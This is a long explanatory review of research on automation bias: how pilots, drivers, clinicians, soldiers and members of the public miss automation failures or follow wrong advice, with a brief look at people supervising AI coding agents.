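Partly automated cars come closer to Mackworth's conditions, because a hazard may appear anywhere on a road full of harmless things. In one simulator study, people watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in such a car, and they got worse at detecting them as the drive went on. They also did worse when hazards could appear in places that were harder to monitor and when they had more events to check. They reported high workload and stress, even though the car was doing the driving.

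Rarity alone can make people miss more targets, even in short tasks. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They can also require stronger evidence before reporting a target, which signal detection theory calls adopting a stricter criterion.

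Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of these extra misses came from people pressing "no" by mistake, out of habit. When they let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group with more realistic luggage images, the effect persisted even when people could make corrections. How much rarity matters therefore seems to depend on how hard the search is.

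Better automation makes this problem worse for a supervisor. Suppose a plant has 1,000 faults a year. An aid that catches 90 per cent of them leaves 100 for the person to find, and one that catches 99 per cent leaves ten. If the person found 80 per cent of the faults that the first aid missed, 20 would get through. With the second aid, only ten would get through even if the person missed them all. Better automation can therefore improve safety even when the person's detection rate falls, but the person adds less protection than their detection rate in an easier test would suggest.

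### Pilots in the simulator

Students with a joystick have little at stake and about ten minutes' practice, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots were used to "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. They flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed without warning or gave false information, and they missed a little over half of the failures they could have caught by checking their displays.

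One of the false messages was an engine fire warning. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded pilots before the flight that they had five other ways to tell whether an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down because of the message. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

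The pilots may not have known that they were breaking their own rule. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember seeing other signs of trouble that had not been there. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on supervisors' accounts of what they checked. It also makes it harder to describe the pilots as deciding to save effort, since a pilot who believes he saw confirming evidence will think he checked.

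Aviation Today also mentions a separate study comparing two kinds of checklist. In it, 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. This comparison is more informative than the engine-fire result because it gives some idea of what pilots would have done without the automation.

The raw rates do not suggest that professionals do better than students. Pilots missed more than half of the failures in their flights, while Skitka's students missed 41 per cent in one experiment and 31 per cent in the other. These rates do not show that pilots are worse either, because the pilots had a more complicated aircraft to manage and faced different events. To settle the question, researchers would have to give both groups the same events on a task that both could do. Greater experience does not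 clearly protect pilots from these errors, and in at least one study experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

Samples are small because realistic simulators and pilots' time are expensive. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) covers a study with 16 pilots. If all 16 pilots in such a study shut down a healthy engine, we could be fairly confident that at least 79 per cent of similar pilots would do the same. If eight did, the true figure could be from about 25 to 75 per cent. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. With eight crews in each group, a difference as large as two crews making the error in one group and six in the other could easily be due to chance.

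The simulator studies therefore support the claim that trained professionals often make these errors, and the engine-fire result is extreme enough to be credible despite the small sample. But they are not precise enough to show how often pilots make these errors or whether a modest change in the cockpit would help. They also can't be used to estimate a rate for real flights. Experimenters pack several failures into a few hours, which should make pilots more suspicious than usual, but pilots may also be less careful in a simulator because mistakes there don't kill anyone.

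Observations of real flights confirm that professional pilots often make monitoring errors. In findings published by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, observers recorded 899 deviations on 60 flights, with between one and 38 on each. Of these, 391 were in monitoring, or about six and a half per flight. On one flight, a first officer who was used to a slightly different version of the Boeing 737 left the pressurisation system in the wrong mode, and neither pilot noticed at first. But these counts cover every kind of monitoring, including watching the other pilot, so they don't show how much automation contributed.

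### Seeing the hazard and doing nothing

From the results so far, the obvious remedy would be to make people look. Car makers try to do this with reminders to keep eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested how well such reminders work in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers.

The drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead. The reminders kept drivers looking at the road and holding the wheel, but 21 of 76 (28 per cent) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, but these did not prevent the crashes.

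Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to the drivers' expectations. After half an hour in which the car had handled everything, some drivers apparently saw the object and assumed the car would deal with it. When they realised it would not, they had too little time left to react. Complacency, in the sense of checking too rarely, cannot explain these omission errors, because the drivers were checking continuously.

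The crash rate might be lower on a public road. People on a test track may assume that the experimenters would keep them safe, and so wait longer before taking over. Some drivers might also hit an object that appeared so suddenly if they were driving by hand. Based on this sample, the true crash rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. Even 19 per cent would be a serious problem for a design that depends on the driver to step in, and it would undermine the idea that a camera pointed at someone's eyes can measure whether they are supervising.

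Earlier laboratory work on wrong advice had found something similar in people who could check an aid's recommendation against other information. Some skipped part of the evidence, some saw that it contradicted the aid but discounted it, and some looked at the contradictory evidence without taking it in. An experimenter who records only where people look or which screens they open would count the last two groups as good supervisors.

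### From gauges to AI agents

Most of these experiments are decades old and used simple machines. Later research has supported their central finding, that people can miss automation failures they are able to see, and has extended it from cockpits to cars. It has given less support to the idea that inattention alone explains these misses, as the test-track crashes show.

Newer monitoring experiments also examine what kind of errors the machine makes. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) does so in a simulated drone task, where people have to avoid collisions with help from an imperfect aid. Such an aid can tend to miss threats or to raise false alarms, and its overall reliability does not show which. The difference matters to a supervisor because the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety if the aid often misses threats, but may be strong evidence if it raises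 many false alarms.

Much less evidence exists for modern AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and described research on automation bias in AI-driven workplaces as limited. Controlled experiments on people supervising AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a long series of actions, seem even scarcer.

The conditions are familiar, however. A programmer who answers email while an agent writes her code has a competing task. If the agent has done well for weeks, she has little reason to read every change, and if a fault doesn't show up for months, she gets no feedback in time to change her habits. The attentional account predicts that she will check less often.

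Her task may also be easier than that of Skitka's students, because she can go back and read the agent's changes at any time, while a student had ten seconds before the gauge returned to normal. But it may be harder because she might read every line of a program and still miss a subtle fault, whereas a red gauge was obvious to anyone who looked. The 59 per cent detection rate in Skitka's experiment is therefore no guide to how many of an agent's mistakes she would catch.

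## Clinicians given wrong advice, and whether experience protects them

When diagnostic software suggests a diagnosis or marks a spot on a scan, the clinician can usually check this against the symptoms or the image. Clinicians have also trained for years to weigh such evidence, so they might resist bad advice better than students using a flight simulator. Researchers have tested this by deliberately putting errors into the advice.

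### A chatbot with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran one such trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with serious errors inserted for three of the six vignettes.

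Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent on average and the other group 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

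These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the flawed group's cases came with correct advice. If the whole 14-point difference arose on the other three cases, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on each of them. Also, only about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. If the wrong advice had no effect on the rest, the difference between the two groups among those who consulted it was about 40 points on each case with wrong advice.

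The comparison group received correct advice, and no group worked without advice, so the trial doesn't show that wrong advice lowered these physicians' scores by 28 or 40 points compared with working alone. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger difference in scores as stronger automation bias, but the difference will also be large if correct advice helps a lot.

Another trial in Pakistan suggests that correct advice may help that much. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training worked on up to six vignettes, also in 75 minutes. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent and those with only conventional resources 42.6 per cent, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. This is almost exactly the 28 points that separated Qazi's groups on the flawed vignettes. The physicians who received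 wrong advice in Qazi's trial may therefore have done about as well as they would have with none, and scored lower than the other group only because that group had correct advice. The match could also be a coincidence, because the two trials may have used different cases and their physicians may have differed in ability. Qazi's trial had no unaided group, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

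### Mammograms with the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap among radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, which guides the patient's next steps. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

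Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size of each group and how long its members had been reading mammograms.

| Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
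| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong advice wrong, but they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists. This looks like strong evidence that experience helps protect clinicians from wrong advice.

The study had no unaided condition, however, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this as a limitation. All three groups did about equally well after right suggestions, but it seems unlikely that someone with five months' practice would match someone with eleven years' if both worked alone. Without unaided scores, the published figures can't show whether experience made radiologists harder to mislead. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 75 per cent of those twelve mammograms correctly without help, and the inexperienced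 ones 50 per cent, then wrong suggestions lowered each group's score by about 30 points and both were equally easy to mislead. If both groups would have scored 60 per cent alone, the inexperienced lost 40 points and the very experienced only about 15.

The inexperienced radiologists may also have had good reason to follow the suggestions. Their median ratings were nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. After ten correct suggestions in a row, they could reasonably believe that following the system would give better results than relying on their own judgement. When a suggestion made a mammogram look more dangerous than it was, inexperienced readers moved towards it significantly more than either of the other groups, perhaps because rating a harmless mammogram as suspicious seems safer than missing a cancer.

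Wrong advice can also affect where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Some of these omission errors therefore happened before the reader had formed an opinion about the tumour, much as students in the flight simulator missed gauges that the aid had not announced.

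### When the same clinicians also work alone

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists had no aid in the first session. In the others they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that they took to be an AI program's, although a member of the research team had chosen every verdict. Twelve verdicts were wrong, with four cancers labelled "normal" and eight clear X-rays labelled "abnormal". The researchers left out one radiologist who had not fully believed that the verdicts came from an AI program.

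Working alone, the other five missed the cancer in an estimated 2.7 per cent of their readings of the four X-rays that showed one. When shown the wrong verdict, they missed it in between 20.7 and 33.0 per cent, depending on the session. These figures are imprecise because five people reading four X-rays gives only 20 readings per session, but the rise was too large to be explained by chance. On the eight clear X-rays, the rate of unnecessary follow-ups rose from 51.4 per cent to between 80.5 and 86.0 per cent.

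Judging by the unaided session, the radiologists would have sent about half of these patients for a scan without the aid. The aid raised that share by roughly 30 percentage points, which is still a large effect for radiologists with up to 14 years in the job.

Unnecessary follow-ups were more common in the session where the radiologists believed the program's verdict would stay in the patient's file (86.0 per cent) than in the one where they believed it would not (80.5 per cent). In the session where the program also drew a box around each suspicious area, they missed 20.7 per cent of the cancers it had wrongly cleared, compared with 33.0 per cent without the boxes. That session always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

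Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which one group read mammograms with computer-aided detection and another without it. When the software missed a cancer, readers using it reported the cancer 21 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for readers without it. The 25-point difference is close to Bernstein's figures, although the readers, the software and the type of image all differed.

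*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found that experience made a visible difference. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

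Three of the nine were trainees with at most a year of neuroradiology. Without the AI, they rated the harmless spots as certainly not aneurysms in 19 of 30 ratings. When the AI had marked the same spots, they gave that rating 7 times out of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three board-certified radiologists changed much less, from 18 "certainly not" ratings to 14, which could be chance. The three neuroradiologists gave that rating 19 times both with and without the AI. With only 30 ratings from three people, a modest effect on specialists is still possible, but one as large as the trainees' is unlikely.

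The trainees also gained the most from the program. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The other two groups were already finding at least 94 per cent, so they had little room to improve. The trainees probably took the program's marks seriously whether or not the marks were right, which would explain both their gain and their false alarms.

Kim's trial focused on false alarms, so it could not show whether the specialists would also have noticed an aneurysm that the program missed. There is some reason to doubt it, since many of the readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. If one of them orders a scan for that reason, the scan counts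 as a commission error in the trial even though she judged the image correctly.

Not every trial with a baseline found a large loss. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays and, in some hospitals, also report on them. Each participant judged three examinations of an arm or hand, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then saw the AI's diagnosis. The AI correctly diagnosed only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

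When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among radiographers. Only the rise was statistically significant, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, so the difference between the groups may be noise. Still, students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 32.7 per cent of cases, compared with 19.3 per cent for radiographers.

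The small losses are still informative because the conditions differed so much from Bernstein's. His radiologists had heard that each program performed well, and they saw its result before reaching their own conclusion. Rainey's participants answered before seeing advice from an aid that was wrong almost half the time, and they gradually lost trust in it.

### Three things called experience

Researchers use "experience" to mean at least three things. The first is skill at the task, or how well a person does on the same kind of case without help. The second is years in the job, which usually bring skill but don't guarantee it. The third is knowledge of AI, which a person can get from using such systems or from training in how they fail. A senior radiologist may have decades of practice but not know what kinds of error new software makes.

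Besides the trials above, three studies address whether experience protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared professors with residents, doctors still training in their specialty. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians an invented disease to treat. The table shows what each study recorded.

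| Study | What the researchers recorded | Kind of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Time spent reading mammograms | Years in the job |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Accuracy without the aid | Skill, for the group as a whole |
| Kim and colleagues | Career stage; accuracy without the aid | Years in the job; skill |
| Rainey and colleagues | Student or qualified; accuracy before seeing the AI's output | Years in the job; skill |
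| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologist or other physician | Specialist training, a rough guide to skill |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | Professor, senior resident or junior resident | Years in the job |
| Vinas and colleagues | Years of professional practice | Years in the job |
| Qazi and colleagues | The same 20 hours of AI training for everyone | Knowledge of AI |
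| Yu and colleagues | Years, chest specialism, use of AI tools, accuracy without the aid | All three |

Yu and colleagues measured all three kinds of experience in the same people. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a lesion or a collapsed part of the lung, with and without predictions from a real AI system. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the true probability on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. These differences are noticeable, since average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

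The researchers split the radiologists by years of practice (up to six, or more), by whether they specialised in the chest and by whether they had used AI tools before, but none of these traits predicted well who would benefit. The researchers then combined the three traits to predict which radiologists would benefit more. Those expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those expected to benefit less improved by 0.09. The margins of error allow for a modest difference between these groups, but nothing close to the 0.83-point difference between the half of radiologists who gained most and the other half.

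Radiologists' skill without the AI did not reliably predict its effect on them either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, because using the same patients for both can make weak readers seem to gain the most, even from a useless aid. A radiologist who misjudges several X-rays on a bad day will probably do better on them next time, whatever help she has. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same patients for both measurements, a strong but false link appeared.

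Other research suggests that beginners gain more from AI assistance. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, compared readers by years of experience in 13 studies, and in several of them the less experienced readers improved more. In one study with 18 readers, those with under five years' experience came to detect lung nodules about as well as those with ten years or more. Grouping readers by years of experience avoids mistaking one bad day for a lack of skill. But many of these studies had only one reader at some level of experience, and one person's results can't show how readers at that level generally perform.

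Yu's and Dratsch's results on experience need not conflict, because they measured different things. Yu's figure is the AI's overall effect across all its predictions, good and bad, while Dratsch found that radiologists' experience made a difference when the advice was wrong. Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time. Beginners gain 20 points when it is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, while veterans gain 13 and lose 2. Both groups then gain 10 points overall, so experience does not predict who benefits, although beginners are far easier to mislead. Yu and colleagues did find that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists' performance worse overall and on half of the 15 findings.

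Senior clinicians may follow advice less often without being much better at choosing when to follow it. In the middle-ear study, clinicians diagnosed images from inside the ear, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, senior residents 84 per cent and junior residents 80 per cent. The AI was usually right, so rejecting its diagnosis was usually a mistake. Professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected it, which was no better than senior residents (14 of 30), though both groups did better than junior residents (eight of 48).

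In the same study, counting every change from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one would overstate the harm from the AI's advice. After seeing the AI's output, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had given the same correct diagnosis as the clinician, so the clinician can't have been following its advice when switching. Only the other 13 could be harmful switches in the sense used here.

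Being a doctor gave no obvious protection in Vinas's experiments. In the first, 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' practice decided which of 60 fictitious patients should receive a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. The classification was wrong, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered the error.

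The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. Their own choices probably helped to hide the AI's error. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65 per cent of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48 per cent of the other. A doctor who noticed only how many patients in each group got better would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups.

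In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the doctors did not realise this. In the first experiment, neither their trust in the AI nor their attitude to AI in general detectably affected whom they treated. Anonymous internet users had made the same errors in earlier experiments by this team.

This result applies only to years in the job, because the disease was made up and nobody could be skilled at treating it. Every doctor saw the labels, so we don't know what they would have concluded without them, or how much the AI contributed to the error. People tend to overrate a treatment they give often if many patients recover, wherever they got the idea that it works. Still, supervisors are supposed to catch a machine's errors by watching its results, and these doctors missed this error after seeing 60 results in a row.

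Knowledge of AI is the kind of experience that hospitals could supply most quickly, but researchers have tested it least. Every physician in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training, so the trial shows that the training did not make them immune to wrong advice, but not whether it helped. The other trial in Pakistan has the same limit. The researchers concluded that their results underline the need for AI education, but they trained both groups, so they measured the value of having the chatbot. Yu recorded only whether radiologists had used any AI tools. The best randomised evidence still comes from Skitka's flight-simulator study, in which students who learned about commission errors made about a third fewer of them.

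Skill is the most plausible protection of the three, because a person who can see the right answer has a reason to overrule the wrong one. Kim's specialists fit this, and so do Gaube's radiologists, who were less likely than the other physicians to give the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. But both comparisons mix skill with seniority or specialty, and Gaube's had no unaided baseline. To isolate skill, researchers would have to measure it on separate cases, as Yu and colleagues did, and then analyze only the cases where the advice was wrong. Any protection would still be partial, since Bernstein's radiologists almost never missed those four cancers on their own but missed them at least a fifth of the time when the aid marked the X-ray as normal.

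### Harm in some cases, benefit overall

Trials with planted errors can't show whether patients would be better off without the aid, because the experimenter decides how often it fails. Real systems usually fail less often than the one in Dratsch's experiment, which was wrong on 30 per cent of the last 40 mammograms.

Suppose 100 women have breast cancer, and an AI marks 90 of the tumours and misses ten. Radiologists working alone would find 71 per cent of each group, or about 64 of the 90 and seven of the ten. With the AI, they would find 85 per cent of the tumours it marks but only 39 per cent of those it misses, as in the eye-tracking experiment. That is about 76 of the 90 and four of the ten, which raises the total from 71 to 80. The aid is worth having, but the women it helps are those whose tumours it marks, while three of the women whose tumours it misses go undiagnosed when a radiologist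 working alone would have found their cancers.

Some of the trials above show this pattern. Kim and colleagues found that aneurysm detection rose from 88 to 97 per cent across all nine readers, with no overall change in false alarms, and that reading time per scan fell by about a quarter. Rainey and colleagues found an overall gain of 4.4 points for students and 7.5 for qualified radiographers, even though the AI was right only 57 per cent of the time. Before seeing its output, participants were right on about half of the examinations, so even a poor aid could help.

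A before-and-after comparison can also exaggerate a benefit. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations alone and reread them four weeks later with a real AI system. With the AI, they picked out 82.3 per cent of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0 per cent. But some of the gain may have come from reading the images a second time, since the residents could see their earlier answers and no group reread the images without the AI.

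Randomised screening trials provide stronger evidence because they use real patients and the AI makes errors at its usual rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

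Radiologists may have found more cancers with AI support and still have overlooked some because the AI had not flagged them. Many of those would later be diagnosed as interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. The trial's final analysis reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The margin of error ran from 35 per cent fewer with AI support to 18 per cent more, which met the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. Of the cancers found either at screening or before the next round, AI-supported reading caught 80.5 per cent and standard reading 73.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

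MASAI is good evidence that AI support can improve breast screening overall, but it doesn't show that the radiologists were free of automation bias. The trial compared two ways of organising the work, so radiologists may well have missed cancers that the AI left unmarked while finding more of the others, as in the example of the 100 women. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women may be overdiagnoses.

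Trials of colonoscopy found a similar gain. In one with 685 patients, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients when software highlighted possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small. In a larger trial the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. Neither trial followed patients long enough to count cancers or tested whether doctors later did worse without the software.

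In these screening tasks, the doctor can inspect the place marked on the image. Open-ended diagnosis gives the doctor less to check, and trials of it have produced conflicting results. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In the Pakistani trial that compared access with no access, physicians gained 27.5 points with access, perhaps because they started much lower, but they still scored 11.5 points below the model alone.

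Physicians therefore seem to reject or overlook a good deal of correct advice from chatbots, while Qazi's trial shows that they also accept some wrong advice. A general warning to trust the chatbot less could stop them from accepting some wrong advice, but it could also make them reject or overlook more correct advice. Which effect would be larger depends on how often the chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, and a trial that plants errors in half of one group's vignettes can't measure that.

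## Soldiers, cadets and the general public

A soldier who doubts a system's identification of an aircraft may have only seconds to decide, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can look at the scan again. The soldier can kill the wrong people by following the system, as happened with Patriot missiles, or by ignoring it, as happened on the USS Vincennes.

The results of experiments on military decisions seem to conflict just as much, partly because the researchers measured quite different things. In one experiment, people reversed their judgement when a robot disagreed at random. In another, soldiers were warier of intelligence from an AI than from a human. In a third, an AI's labels had no detectable effect on officer cadets.

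### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

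All participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and an unobstructed view, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. The last five of these were harder than the first five.

Participants first answered on their own. A "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

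The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so the aid's reliability was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Participants heard only about its testing. They changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. Random advice on a two-way choice agrees with the first answer about half the time, however skilled the person is, so if every change came after a disagreement, people gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements. The true figure is probably lower, since some people may have changed an answer that the aid had confirmed.

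When the advisers were well tested, the human analyst persuaded participants more often than the AI did, but the AI was more persuasive when the advisers were still in testing. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

### Reliance and knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's knowledge of AI affected their reliance on it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it and those who knew a little to trust it too much, because a little knowledge tends to make people overconfident (the Dunning–Kruger effect). They expected people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted.

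To test this, they gave each participant an AI background score between 0 and 1. The score combined a two-question quiz on AI, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming and using AI applications. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

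The rise is better supported than the fall. The curve comes from an equation for the log-odds of changing an answer, a way of expressing a probability that suits this kind of model:

change in log-odds = 1.289 × score − 1.547 × score²

The equation peaks at a score of about 0.42. But the average participant scored 0.23, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The 16 per cent figure is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the equation gives about 19 per cent, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. Very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of some 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right.

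The raw averages, which don't depend on the equation, peak near the average score, then decline and level off. So there is reasonable evidence that reliance rises with a little knowledge and then stops rising, but much weaker evidence that experts rely on AI less than complete beginners do.

The curve also shows reliance, which is not the same as automation bias. The researchers counted every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. In an additional analysis, they looked at people who had done badly during practice. About half of the changes these people made on the AI's advice were corrections when their AI background was low, and nearly 70 per cent were when it was high. This suggests that knowledge helped people choose when to follow the AI, though again few people had much of it.

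A more basic difficulty is that most participants could hardly do the task. During practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5, and their scores varied only slightly more than guesses would. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser, and good reason to do so if the adviser has "undergone extensive testing". Many of the public's harmful switches may therefore have been sensible decisions at the time.

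Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by saying there was no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to do this task differently, but a later experiment with cadets gives a reason to expect a difference.

### The West Point comparison

Researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the practice rounds, the cadets averaged 77 per cent and the survey group 52 per cent.

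The researchers' main comparison used only the rounds with AI advice in the easier half of the test, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. The researchers also reported "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

Later in the same paper, a regression restricted to trials with wrong advice gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both pairs of figures describe the same behaviour, but the earlier rates also count trials with right advice in the denominator. Each of the 702 members of the public did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so we would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The researchers' total is 1,592, which means they divided by all of these trials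 to get the earlier rate. About half the trials had wrong advice, so removing the others roughly doubles the rate.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials in which people followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of the trials with wrong advice (taken as half) | 18% | 8% |
| Share of those that people first answered correctly (taken from practice scores) | 35% | 10% |

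The last row shows harmful switches as a share of the opportunities to make one. This is a rough estimate, because people were probably less accurate under time pressure than during practice. It changes the gap between the groups as well as the rates, because cadets started with more correct answers and so had more chances to switch away from one. By this measure, the public made harmful switches more than three times as often as cadets.

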